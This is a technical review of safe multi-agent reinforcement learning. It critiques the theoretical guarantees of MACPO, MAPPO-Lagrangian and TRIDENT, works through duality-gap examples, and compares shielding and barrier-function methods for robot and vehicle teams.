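The order in which agents update affects the reward. If two cars are waiting at a junction and update at the same moment, each may learn that entering earns a higher reward as long as the other waits, and then both enter. When they update in turn, the second car takes the first car's change into account. The advantage of a joint action equals a sum with one term per agent, each computed given the actions of the agents before it. If every agent makes its own term non-negative, so is the sum.

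For the costs, the algorithm relies on a bound that Gu and colleagues state as Lemma 4.3. If $\pi$ is the old joint policy and $\bar\pi$ the new one, then

$$J^i_j(\bar\pi) \le J^i_j(\pi) + L^i_j(\bar\pi^i) + \nu^i_j \sum_{h=1}^{n} D^{\max}(\pi^h, \bar\pi^h), \qquad \nu^i_j = \frac{4\gamma \max|A^i_j|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $L^i_j$ is the predicted change in cost from agent $i$'s own new policy, and $A^i_j$ is its cost advantage. The last term is a safety margin that covers the prediction error and grows with the size of each agent's policy change. Theorem 4.4 states that every policy the algorithm produces meets all thresholds and earns at least as much reward as the one before. This includes the initial policy, so the theorem requires a starting policy that meets the thresholds, but the pseudocode allows an unsafe one.

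### What the penalty coefficient implies

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest advantage of 1, the coefficient $\nu$ is $4 \times 0.99 / 0.01^2 = 39{,}600$. Suppose the current policy has an expected cost of zero and the threshold is 0.1. Even if the predicted change in cost is zero, the agents' divergences can then total at most 0.1/39,600, or about 0.0000025.

That is a very small change in behaviour. An agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability could raise the probability of one from 50% to 50.11% in a single update. It would need more than 400 updates to reach 90%, or about 1,300 if ten agents shared the allowance equally, and each update would require exact advantages for every state and action. The steps would become even smaller if the expected cost got closer to the threshold.

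Practical algorithms in this family take far larger steps. A common limit on the divergence is 0.01, almost 4,000 times the figure above. With a step of that size, the margin alone is 396, but an agent whose cost is at most 1 per step can never have a discounted total above 100. Every policy therefore satisfies the bound, so it provides no evidence that a particular policy is safe.

A higher discount factor brings the constraint closer to a limit on actual collisions, but the theorem then permits only smaller policy updates. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a collision at step 200 counts as 0.82, so a threshold of 0.1 allows one in at most 12% of episodes. However, the coefficient rises about a hundredfold, to almost four million.

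### The cost bound leaves out other agents' changes

The lemma also has a more basic fault, which is that the predicted change $L^i_j$ depends only on agent $i$'s new policy, whereas agent $i$'s cost depends on what all the agents do. An example with two cars at a junction contradicts the bound.

Suppose car 1 enters half the time and car 2 always waits. If both enter, they collide at the next step, which costs car 1 one unit and ends the run. Car 1's expected cost is zero whatever it does, so all its cost advantages are zero, and so is the coefficient $\nu$. Now car 2 starts to enter half the time, while car 1 changes nothing. According to the lemma, car 1's expected cost is still at most zero. Its true value is

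$$0.99 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.2475.$$

A larger coefficient would not solve the problem in general. For small changes in car 2's policy, car 1's cost rises in proportion to the change, but the divergence rises with its square, so when the change is small enough, the penalty is always less than the rise in cost. This can be fixed by replacing $L^i_j$ with the predicted effect of all agents' new policies on agent $i$'s cost. The standard single-agent argument then applies to the joint policy. However, each agent must now check how its change affects every other agent's costs, whereas in Gu and colleagues' method an agent need consider only its own, which they present as an important feature.

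The same omission lets several agents use the same slack in the cost limit. Suppose both cars enter with probability 0.31 and a collision costs each of them 1. Each car's expected cost is then about 0.096, just under a threshold of 0.1. Either car could raise its probability to 0.32 and stay within the threshold if the other stayed at 0.31, but if both do so, the expected cost rises to about 0.102. In the theoretical algorithm, a very large penalty keeps such overshoots very small. The practical version drops that penalty, and adding agents means more of them can use the same slack.

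### What the practical algorithm approximates

No computer can evaluate the theoretical algorithm for a robot with continuous states. The version of MACPO that Gu and colleagues tested represents policies with neural networks and departs from the theorem in several ways.

| Theorem | Practical algorithm | What no longer follows |
|---|---|---|
| Limits the largest policy change over all states | Limits the average change over visited states | That behaviour in rare states stays similar |
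| Adds a penalty for policy changes to each predicted cost | Uses the predicted cost without the penalty | That the true cost is below the prediction |
| Solves each agent's problem exactly | Uses linear approximations of reward and cost and a quadratic one of the divergence | That the chosen policy meets even the predicted limit |
| Uses exact advantages | Estimates them from sampled runs | That the current policy is known to be feasible |
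| Starts from a feasible policy | Allows an unsafe start | That early policies are feasible |

Even estimating the expected cost takes many runs. If each run has a cost of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, it takes about 3,500 runs to estimate the expected cost to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The policy also changes after every iteration, which can change the expected cost.

Gu and colleagues expect the practical algorithm to sometimes produce an infeasible policy. With a single constraint, the agent then takes a recovery step, which lowers its predicted cost and ignores the reward. They argue that recovery is easy because each update is small. This is reasonable, but they don't prove it or bound the number of steps, and the equipment operates under an infeasible policy until the agent recovers.

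With these changes, the theorem no longer guarantees feasibility at every iteration or steady improvement, although the paper's abstract claims both for its two algorithms. The method is still well motivated, and it reduced costs to near zero in simulated robot tasks.

### MAPPO-Lagrangian: a price on cost

The other algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, turns the constraint into a penalty. Each agent maximises its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost above the threshold, where $\lambda \ge 0$ is a Lagrange multiplier. At $\lambda = 2$, the agent gives up as much as two units of reward to avoid one unit of cost. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the estimated cost is above the threshold and lowers it when the cost is below.

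MAPPO-Lagrangian is easier to program than MACPO, which uses a matrix of second derivatives that has ten billion entries for a network with 100,000 parameters. MAPPO-Lagrangian instead uses clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update. If the fraction is 20%, for example, raising an action's probability from 10% to more than 12% improves the objective no more than raising it to 12%.

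The Lagrange multiplier rises in response to violations, so it cannot rule them out. The agents continue to exceed the cost limit until the multiplier is large enough to change their behaviour. Gu and colleagues found that the five gradient steps they allowed per update could be too few to solve the constrained problem early in training. They describe MACPO's constraints as hard and MAPPO-Lagrangian's as soft. For the practical versions, this distinction refers to how the algorithms search, since neither is proven to satisfy the constraints at every iteration.

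It is also unclear what value the multiplier should settle at. Gu and colleagues justify the multiplier with a max-min problem, which chooses the policy first and then the worst multiplier for that policy. Here, any policy that breaks the constraint has a value of minus infinity, so only feasible policies can be optimal. They then state the agent's learning problem in the reverse order, as a min-max problem. The two problems can have different values, and for independent agents the difference can be large.

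### Why independent agents have a duality gap

Suppose two robots can lift a heavy panel together. If both lift, they receive a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 for the strain on their motors. If only one lifts, the panel tips, and they receive no reward and a cost of 1. If neither lifts, the reward and cost are both zero. The expected cost may not exceed 0.5.

Let the robots lift with probabilities $p$ and $q$, chosen independently. The expected reward is $pq$, and the expected cost is the probability that at least one of them lifts. The constraint is therefore

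$$1 - (1-p)(1-q) \le 0.5.$$

The best choice is $p = q = 1 - \sqrt{0.5} = 0.293$, which earns $0.293^2 = 0.086$.

Now replace the constraint with a price $\lambda$. The robots maximise expected reward minus $\lambda$ times (expected cost − 0.5). For a fixed price, one of the four joint actions is always a best choice. Both lifting gives $1 - 0.5\lambda$ and both resting gives $0.5\lambda$, while a mismatch is never better than resting. The dual value is the smallest value that any price can achieve for this maximum:

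$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max(1 - 0.5\lambda,\ 0.5\lambda) = 0.5 \quad \text{at } \lambda = 1.$$

The duality gap is the difference between the dual value and the best feasible reward, here 0.5 − 0.086 = 0.414. No value of the Lagrange multiplier (the penalty per unit of cost) leads the robots to their best independent policy. They always lift, at twice the permitted cost, when the multiplier is below 1, and always rest, earning nothing, when it is above 1. A learning algorithm that adjusts the multiplier may switch back and forth between these two policies. Averaged over training, the robots can then meet the limit and earn 0.5, but an engineer who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets one that either always lifts or always rests.

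The robots can close the gap by sharing a coin flip. If both lift on heads and rest on tails, they earn 0.5 at an expected cost of exactly 0.5. If each robot instead lifts independently with probability 0.5, their actions differ half the time, and they earn only 0.25 at an expected cost of 0.75.

Updating one robot at a time avoids that drawback, but the robots can get stuck at a poor joint policy. Suppose robot 1 lifts half the time and robot 2 never does. The expected cost is 0.5 and the reward is zero. Robot 1 gains nothing by changing its policy, and robot 2 cannot start to lift without breaking the limit. They stay at zero reward, although another feasible pair of policies earns 0.086. Their policies form a constrained Nash equilibrium, which is a feasible joint policy that no agent can improve on its own.

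### Conflicting results on duality

Much of the confidence in Lagrangian methods comes from single-agent theory. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero for one agent if rewards are bounded and at least one policy satisfies every constraint with some margin (Slater's condition).

The proof describes a policy by the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and takes each action there. For a single agent, any weighted average of two policies' frequencies can be produced by some policy, so the set of achievable frequencies is convex. Expected reward and cost are also linear in these frequencies, which makes the problem a linear program, and the method of Lagrange multipliers therefore works.

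Paternain and colleagues assume that a policy can use any distribution over actions in each state. A central computer that controls both lifting robots can do this, for example by using the shared coin. The assumption fails when the robots randomise independently, because the probability of each joint action must then be a product of the robots' individual probabilities, and the average of two such products is usually not a product.

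Even for one agent, a neural network may not represent the best policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy to within $\epsilon$ in every state, the visit frequencies differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 1, half the largest possible difference. The error introduced by using a network vanishes as networks improve, but the bound is weak for a network with a 1% error.

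Khan and Subramanian (2023) claim in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* that the duality gap is also zero for several agents. They model a team whose members each observe only part of the state, and they emphasise that the agents randomise without a shared source of randomness. An expanded paper, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023), repeats the theorem and builds on it a learning method that uses Lagrange multipliers.

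The lifting robots are a counterexample to this theorem. If they act only once and all later costs are zero, their task has finitely many actions, bounded costs and, because the robots can rest, a policy well within the limit. It therefore meets all the theorem's premises, but the gap is still 0.414.

The expanded paper's proof wrongly treats the agents' policies as a convex set. There are two ways to average "both lift" and "both rest". Averaging each robot's policy separately keeps the robots independent, but the cost becomes 0.75 instead of the average, 0.5. Averaging their joint behaviour gives the right cost, but requires the robots to share a coin flip. The minimax theorem used in the proof requires a single kind of averaging that keeps the robots independent and never makes the priced objective worse than the average.

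In later work, Khan and Subramanian (2025), in *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*, take the opposite position. They write that independent randomisation generally produces a non-convex set, so strong duality may fail, and that earlier results show joint randomisation to be necessary in general. The 2023 theorem is therefore best treated as superseded when justifying a price-based method for independent agents.

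The 2025 paper also shows that if each agent independently draws a whole policy at random before the run, the team can achieve only what it could already achieve with independent random actions. If the agents draw their policies jointly, the set of what the team can achieve becomes convex. With finitely many possible observations, one joint draw at the start is as powerful as a coordinator who sends random instructions throughout the run, based on what all agents can observe. One agent could make the draw and send the result to the others before they start, after which they need no further messages about it.

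The shared coin improves the reward but may not improve safety. With it, the lifting robots incur the full cost in half of their runs and none in the rest. If the cost were a collision, the "optimal" solution would make the robots crash whenever the coin landed on heads. An operator might well prefer the independent policy, despite its lower reward, or a different form of constraint.

Coordination is difficult even without a safety limit. Khan and Subramanian note that planning for a team with partial observations is NEXP-complete, which means no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. Duality would not remove this difficulty, since an algorithm would still have to find the team's best policy for every value of the Lagrange multiplier.

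### TRIDENT and the growth of total violations

Meng, Li and colleagues (2026) claim a stronger result in *TRIDENT*, whose subtitle describes its MARL as "provably safe". They consider systems such as drone teams that relay data for rescue workers. Each drone makes a discrete choice, such as which server to use, and continuous ones, such as its speed. TRIDENT corrects the learning signal for discrete choices, updates one agent at a time under constraints, and uses a physical model to predict part of the reward. When the current policy exceeds a limit, a recovery step lowers the cost.

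Over $K$ training iterations, the safety theorem bounds the sum of the amounts by which the expected cost $V_c$ exceeds its limit $d$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\ V_c^{\pi_t} - d\big) = O\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{K}{1-\gamma}}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the excess that each recovery step should remove. The average excess per iteration shrinks as training continues, but the permitted total keeps growing. With 100 times as many iterations, the total may be ten times as large and the average a tenth. This is a promise of gradual improvement. It allows infeasible policies at any stage, although Meng and colleagues describe the method as enforcing feasibility at every iteration.

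The bound is also too large to be informative for a typical training run. With $\alpha = 0.1$ (the value used in the experiments), $\gamma = 0.99$ and 20,000 iterations, the expression in brackets is about 14,000, or an average excess of 0.7 per iteration, and the bound multiplies this by an unstated constant. The sum counts only cost above the limit, so it excludes crashes that the limit allows.

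The proof has gaps as well. To learn discrete choices, TRIDENT replaces them with smooth approximations, whose error falls with a temperature $\tau$. Meng and colleagues write the learning signal as $J(\tau) = J_0 + \tau J_1 + \tau^2 J_2 + \dots$, where $J_0$ is the correct value, and combine the signals at $\tau$ and at a fixed higher temperature $\tau_0$:

$$(1+\lambda)J(\tau) - \lambda J(\tau_0), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau}{\tau_0 - \tau}.$$

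The $J_1$ term cancels, as intended. The coefficient of $J_2$ is

$$(1+\lambda)\tau^2 - \lambda\tau_0^2 = -\tau\tau_0.$$

Since $\tau_0$ is fixed, the remaining error is proportional to $\tau$, as it was before the correction. Meng and colleagues derive nearly the same expression but conclude that the error is proportional to $\tau^2$. Their experiments use $\tau_0 = 1$ and a final $\tau$ of 0.1, so the factor is 0.1, not 0.01.

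The safety proof also assumes that the temperature falls towards zero, so that the errors add up to a finite amount over an unlimited training run. In the algorithm, the temperature stops falling at 0.1, after about 4,600 iterations. From then on, each iteration can add an error of the same size, and the bound on total violations grows in proportion to $K$. Meng and colleagues set out to avoid this growth, which they attribute to simpler combinations of existing methods.

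The proof also assumes that each recovery step removes a fixed fraction of the excess cost, but the algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step and does not check the result. The theorem requires the permitted policy change to shrink as the planned training gets longer, but the limit reported for the experiments is fixed at 0.01. The claim of provable safety is therefore not established, even in the weak sense that total excess cost grows slowly.

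The simulation results are better than the theory. With four drones, TRIDENT exceeded the energy limit 0.8% of the time and fell short of the required coverage 0.6% of the time. The paper adds these percentages to get a total of 1.4, compared with 5.9 for MACPO and 31.0 for MADDPG, an algorithm without safety constraints. With 32 drones, the totals were 12.4 for TRIDENT and 58.3 for MACPO. These figures measure only energy and coverage violations, so they do not show how often drones collided.

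Meng and colleagues also removed one component at a time. The total rose only from 1.4 to 2.1 without the corrected learning signal, but it rose to 8.3 when a price-based update replaced the constrained one. Most of the measured benefit seems to come from the constrained update, not from the corrected learning signal, whose error bound is faulty. The claimed 13.5% reward advantage over the strongest unconstrained competitor is also too high. That figure matches the comparison with MADDPG, but the strongest competitor in the same table is FACMAC, which trails TRIDENT by 7.7%.

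Meng and colleagues report no training collisions for TRIDENT and 2.1 for MACPO in a simulated junction with eight vehicles. A learner with a shield to block unsafe actions also had no collisions. It earned less reward than TRIDENT (39.8 against 47.8), but its safety did not depend on an estimate of expected cost.

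## Shields that block unsafe actions in a finite model

A shield checks each action before the equipment carries it out. It needs a model of what can happen next, but no estimate of expected cost. If the model has finitely many states, a computer can work out in advance which states still let the agents avoid a violation, and the shield blocks any action that could take them outside those states. With such a model, engineers get the strictest kind of guarantee, that no violation will ever occur, from the first training step onwards.

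### From a written rule to a shield

Engineers usually write the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Adalat and colleagues use its safety fragment, whose formulas combine simple statements, such as "robot 1 is in cell 5", and their negations with "and", "or" and two time operators. $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at the next step. $\varphi\,\mathsf{W}\,\psi$ means that $\varphi$ holds until $\psi$ does, or forever if $\psi$ never does. "Always $\varphi$", written $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$, is short for $\varphi\,\mathsf{W}\,\text{false}$. The rule "never two robots in one cell" becomes

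$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg\,\text{same cell}.$$

A rule can also depend on earlier events. For example, $\mathsf{G}(\neg\,\text{alarm} \lor (\text{stopped}\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{reset}))$ requires the robots to stay stopped after an alarm until someone resets it. The fragment cannot express "every robot eventually reaches its goal", because a robot that has not reached its goal might still reach it later.

Any breach of a safety rule is complete after finitely many steps, so it can be detected by a finite automaton, a small machine that reads one step at a time and enters a permanent bad state as soon as a breach occurs. The rule about cells needs two automaton states, "intact" and "broken". The alarm rule needs a third to record that an alarm has gone off and nobody has reset it.

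*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021), which introduced shields to MARL, combines this automaton with a coarse model of the environment. In the paper's example, a blue and an orange robot share a corridor of six cells, and the model records only the signed distance $d$ between them. The rule forbids $d = 0$ and any move in which adjacent robots drive into or through each other. Each state of the combined model pairs a distance with a state of the automaton.

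The computer then treats the combined model as a game. The environment chooses an observation $l$ that the model allows, the agents reply with a joint action $a$, and the agents win if the automaton never enters a bad state. The solver starts with the set $W_0$ of all states in which the rule is intact, and repeatedly removes those from which the agents cannot be sure to stay in the set:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, g \in W_k : \text{for every } l \text{ there is an } a \text{ with } \delta(g, l, a) \in W_k \,\}.$$

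Here $\delta$ gives the next state. When no more states are removed, the remaining states form the winning region, which is a safe set for the finite model.

In the corridor the solver finishes quickly, because robots that stand still never collide. It needs repeated passes when robots have momentum. Suppose a robot approaches a parked one and can change its speed by at most one cell per step before each move. At speed 3 with two free cells ahead, it has broken no rule but can no longer avoid a crash, because it must move at least two cells now and at least one more at the next step. The first pass removes states in which a crash at the next step is unavoidable, such as speed 2 with no free cell. The second pass removes speed 3 with two free cells but keeps speed 3 with three, because the robot can still stop in time.

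The shield permits a joint action only if every outcome in the model stays in the winning region. If a run starts in that region, every execution possible in the model obeys the rule, whatever the agents' policies are. The guarantee therefore covers random exploration early in training as well as the finished policy. It does not require transition probabilities. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* instead lists the possible transitions, so the shield accounts for every outcome in the model, however unlikely.

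### Central and factored shields

A central shield monitors the joint action of all agents. If the action is unsafe, the shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' choices as possible. For example, if a blue robot chooses to stay and the orange robot beside it chooses to move left into the same cell, the shield makes both stay and gives the orange robot a penalty of 1. The penalty helps the robot learn, but the safety guarantee does not depend on it. Without a shield, raising the collision penalty for independent learners did not eliminate collisions, and on two of four maps the agents learned to stop pursuing their targets.

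The weakness of a central shield is its size, because the number of joint positions, like the number of joint actions, grows exponentially with the number of agents. On a map with 100 cells, two robots have 10,000 joint positions and four have 100 million. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps.

Their second design, the factored shield, divides the map into blocks of, for example, three by three cells, each with its own shield for the robots inside it. To cross a border, a robot needs permission from the shields on both sides, and without both it stays where it is. Each shield must therefore account for a departing robot coming straight back to its old cell, so a second robot cannot move into a border cell while the first is leaving it. The method also requires "stay" to be a safe action at all times, which is not true for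 a car on a highway. If many robots gather in one block, the shield for that block is as hard to compute as a central one.

### Dynamic shields

*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) addresses the problem of scale with shields that change as the agents move. Each agent starts with its own shield. When agents come close to each other, their shields merge into one that considers them jointly, and when they separate, it splits again. Agents therefore don't have to wait at fixed borders. Each shield solves the game for only the next $k$ steps, so that the computation is fast enough to run during operation. If all the agents gather in one place, the method falls back to a central shield.

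The short horizon weakens the guarantee. Suppose the braking robot is at speed 3 with eight free cells ahead, and $k = 3$. It can move 3, 3 and then 2 cells without a crash, so the shield permits these moves. The robot is then right behind the parked one at speed 2, and no safe action is left for the next shield to permit. In the pseudocode, a group of agents keeps its shield until the shield expires, so a longer horizon only postpones the problem.

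Xiao and colleagues prove that the states within each horizon are safe, but not that the next shield starts in its own winning region. *Compositional Shielding* likewise objects that a $k$-step shield does not guarantee safety at all times. One remedy would be to require every horizon to end in a state from which the robots can stop.

### Separate masks and a promise

If agents cannot communicate once deployed, each needs its own list of permitted actions, called a mask. Separate masks can exclude safe joint actions that a central shield would permit. In Adalat and colleagues' junction example, each of two agents either waits (0) or enters (1), and only (1,1) is unsafe. A central shield permits the other three joint actions. Separate masks $M^1$ and $M^2$ permit every combination in $M^1 \times M^2$, so they cannot permit both (1,0) and (0,1) without also permitting (1,1).

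Masks that must be safe whatever the other agent does leave only (0,0), as the cautious rule did. If agent 2 promises $\mathsf{G}(p_2 = 0)$, where $p_2$ is its choice, agent 1 may choose freely:

$$\{0,1\} \times \{0\} = \{(0,0),\ (1,0)\}.$$

This allows (1,0) again but rules out (0,1). The loss grows with the number of agents. If at most one of $n$ agents may choose 1, there are $n+1$ safe joint actions, but separate masks can allow only two of them at any moment, or two out of eleven for ten agents. A shared signal, such as a traffic light, at least lets the agents take turns.

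Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive such masks from a central shield. As Adalat and colleagues describe the method, it starts from one safe joint action in each situation. It then adds actions to the agents' masks one at a time, as long as every combination remains safe and each agent can still identify the shield's next state. In the example, it could start from (0,0), add 1 to agent 1's mask, and then refuse to add 1 to agent 2's, which gives the same masks as the promise. But if it tried agent 2 first, it would allow (0,1) and rule out (1,0), which has the higher reward. The agents don't need to communicate, but the problem of scale remains because engineers must compute the central shield first.

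### Promises in order and in a circle

*Compositional Shielding* avoids the central computation by ordering the agents. Each agent's shield may rely only on the guarantees of agents earlier in the order, so the first agent's shield relies on none.

The study's main example is a platoon in which each car must keep the gap to the car ahead between 0 and 200 metres. A car cannot stop the one behind from hitting it, and in the model a collision brings both to an uncontrolled halt. A shield for one car alone therefore cannot guarantee that car's gap if there is another car behind it. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee that it will not hit the car in front. The guarantee for the car in front can then be based on this one, and so on up the line.

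A second example has ten chemical production units that supply each other. One unit's outside supplier may not provide enough to meet demand, so the unit's shield also relies on guarantees that the units feeding it will not run empty. An engineer still has to find suitable guarantees, which the study calls "an art".

Such an order exists only if the promises do not depend on each other in a circle. Suppose car 1 promises to stay out of a junction provided that car 2 stays out, and car 2 promises to stay out provided that car 1 does. If both enter, neither has broken its promise, because neither condition was met, so the two promises alone do not guarantee that either car stays out.

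Adalat and colleagues make circular promises sound by checking all of them together. A contract contains one promise $\varphi_i$ per agent, with its own automaton. The computer combines these automata with the model of the environment and looks for the largest set $W$ of combined states with two properties. No promise is broken in any state of $W$, and each state has non-empty masks $R^1, \dots, R^n$ such that

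$$\text{every joint action in } R^1 \times \dots \times R^n \text{ leads only to states in } W.$$

The contract passes if its promises together imply the global rule and every possible starting state is in $W$. The promises then hold at every step, by induction on time. They hold at the start, and if they hold at one step, the masks ensure that they hold at the next, for every combination of choices. The argument is not circular, because each agent relies only on what the others have done so far and on the masks they are using now. The proof assumes that every agent obeys its own mask.

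In one test task, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs to a goal. Until the runner reaches the goal, the rule requires that it can always get back. A shield that assumes the other agents might do anything must keep the runner out of the doorways. If both door-holders are guaranteed to stay on their plates, the shield can let the runner through.

The method can search for promises automatically, up to a small formula size. The learner then trains for several episodes at a time under different certified contracts and favours those with the best recent team reward. It changes contracts only between episodes, so each episode starts in a state that its contract covers. If no contract in the library allows the best safe policy, the learner cannot find that policy.

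### Results in simulation

Melcer and colleagues report that decentralised shields performed about as well as central ones in several tasks. The collision results in the table come from a poster by Melcer (2024). Unless otherwise noted, the table compares each kind of shield with learning without a shield.

| Shield | Tasks and agents | Violations with the shield | Effect on reward | Cost of computing it |
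|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central (ElSayed-Aly and colleagues) | Four grid maps, 2 agents | None; on average 0.2 to 0.9 collisions without | Higher on three maps, slightly lower on one | Under two minutes; failed above 2 agents |
| Factored (ElSayed-Aly and colleagues) | The same maps; two navigation tasks with 4 agents | None; 207 and 14,419 collisions in training for navigation without | Lower on two maps and in one navigation task | Under two minutes |
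| Decentralised (Melcer and colleagues) | Grid tasks, including one with momentum | None; thousands of collisions in training without | About the same as with a central shield | Needs a central shield first |
| Dynamic (Xiao and colleagues) | Grid maps with 4 agents; navigation with 4 to 12 | None with known dynamics; up to 43.5 collisions with penalties only | In navigation, at least as high as with penalties only | Recomputed during operation; no analysis of time |
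| Ordered promises (*Compositional Shielding*) | Platoon with 9 controlled cars; plant with 10 units | None observed in the platoon | Cost 57% above the best unshielded policy in the platoon, 41% below in the plant | 6.5 seconds; under one second |
| Contracts (Adalat and colleagues) | Six tasks, 2 or 3 agents | Excluded by the proof | Better than separate masks where these exist; close to a central shield | Up to 12,001 contracts checked; reported training times exclude this |

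The zeros in the table are weak evidence on their own. The simulator in these tests generally behaves as the model does, so the theorem already implies a zero and the test mainly checks the implementation. A zero can also occur without any guarantee. On one of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' maps, independent learners had no collisions in the evaluation and received slightly more reward than a different algorithm with a central shield (77.3 against 73.9).

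In the platoon, the cost is the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds. The shielded cars' best result, 26,435, corresponds to an average gap of about 29 metres, compared with 19 metres for the best unshielded policy. The unshielded cars drove closer together by risking a crash. Training was much more reliable with the shield, as other unshielded runs often had costs above 100,000, mainly because of penalties for violations.

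Adalat and colleagues' method is more general than the ordered one, but they tested it on much smaller problems. Their platoon has two controlled cars, speeds from 0 to 2 and gaps below 20, whereas *Compositional Shielding* has nine controlled cars, speeds from −10 to 20 metres per second and gaps up to 200 metres. Their problems are smaller because the joint check covers the whole environment and every promise automaton at once, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents, as a central shield does.

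The automatic search also found few useful contracts. In the foraging task, 390 of 4,097 candidate contracts passed, but only one was stricter than the global rule. No task had more than two such contracts. Not all the rules concern physical safety. The foraging rule forbids failed attempts to pick up food, and the warehouse rule forbids blocking a loaded robot. The reward curves do show a clear benefit from coordination, because in three of the six tasks ordinary separate masks could not enforce the chosen rule.

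### Agents that see only part of the state

A mask is useful only if the agent can work out which mask applies. Adalat and colleagues assume that each agent can determine its mask from the active contract and its own observations. In *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) note that earlier multi-agent shields required all agents to observe the same information. They extend the approach to agents with different observations.

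*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives each robot a shield that tracks every state the team could be in, given that robot's observations. The shield permits only actions that are safe in all of those states. A fixed schedule can also replace observations. In one example, two blind robots follow a fixed sequence of safe positions and both reach their targets, because each robot can work out where the other must be by counting steps.

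Yang and Yoshida also tested robots on small grids that choose at random from the permitted actions. On a four-by-four grid with seven free cells, two robots without a shield collided in 73% of runs. Both shields tested prevented every collision, but the cautious one usually kept the robots where they were, and they all reached their targets in at most 6% of runs. With the more permissive one, two robots that could see two cells away succeeded in 93% of runs.

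The permissive shield ran out of safe actions in 41% of runs when three robots could see only one cell away, and in 2% when they could see two cells away. These cases count as shield failures, not collisions, but a real robot must still do something when it has no safe action left. For continuous motion, some shields instead simulate a backup controller before each action to check that it can still take over.

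### When the machine differs from the model

The guarantee applies to real equipment only if the model includes every transition the equipment can make. For example, the warehouse robot needs 1.1 metres to stop. If the cells are one metre wide and in the model "stay" stops the robot at once, the shield can classify "stay" as safe even though the real robot can roll into the next cell.

Engineers can add this drift to the model, but the model must then record whether each robot is moving. Otherwise the model would allow even a parked robot to drift forever, and there might be no winning region. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues avoided such a mismatch in their navigation tasks by changing the simulator so that agents could only occupy positions in steps of 0.1. Adalat and colleagues assume a finite model that is exact for the shield's purposes.

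The rule must also cover every dangerous event. Yang and Yoshida forbid two robots from ending a step in the same cell, but for simplicity they allow them to swap cells. Two real robots that tried to swap places in an aisle would crash head-on without breaking the rule. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' rule for the corridor forbids swaps.

The labels that connect the rule to the world can be wrong as well. In the task with doors and plates, the label "the runner can get back" accounts for walls and closed doors but ignores other agents, so the rule can hold while another agent blocks the runner's way. Sensor and software errors also make labels wrong. For example, a shield that relied on the faulty direction records from the 100-car test would have checked the wrong state.

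The premise that the model is small enough to solve is the easiest to check, because the solver either finishes or does not. *Compositional Shielding* reports stopping the computation of a central shield for two controlled cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. If speeds take 16 values and gaps are whole metres, that problem has about 160 million states, and the ten-car platoon has more than $10^{32}$. With the maximum gap reduced to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the ordered shield took 3 seconds. Each car's local problem stays small because it includes only two speeds and one gap.

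If engineers have no model, the agents must learn one, and the guarantee becomes much weaker. Melcer's *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments* claims to prevent all violations only where a model is available. Xiao and colleagues used 300,000 simulated trials with random actions to train a neural network that predicts the agents' next positions. On real equipment, no shield would protect the agents during those trials.

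In tests with the learned model, the safety rate, apparently the share of time steps without a collision, stayed above 90% with four and eight agents. That is a low threshold, because if each step were independently safe with probability 90%, only 7% of 25-step runs would avoid collisions. The tests removed the agents' brake action, so some collisions may have been unavoidable. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the learned model can accumulate and undermine the guarantee.

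## Barrier functions and backup controllers with a known model

A shield for a finite model works from a list of states that a solver has checked in advance. Cars and drones can have infinitely many positions and speeds, so a solver can't check their states one by one. Engineers who know the equations of motion can instead use a control barrier function, a formula that limits the agents' actions in any state. They can also simulate each proposed action followed by a backup controller, to check that the controller could still bring every agent to a safe stop.

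### The barrier condition and the safety filter

A control barrier function $h(x)$ is non-negative when the joint state $x$ is in the safe set and negative outside it. The agents may take a joint action $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha > 0$ is a constant that the engineer chooses. Deep inside the safe set, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. At the edge it is zero and may not fall at all. If the inequality holds at all times, $h$ never drops below $h(x_0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. This guarantee excludes every violation, but it has two demanding premises: the model must be exact, and the agents must always have an action that satisfies the inequality.

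A safety filter applies this condition to a learned policy. The policy proposes a joint action $u_{\text{prop}}$, and the filter solves

$$\min_u \ \|u - u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h_c(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h_c(x) \ \text{ for every constraint } c,$$

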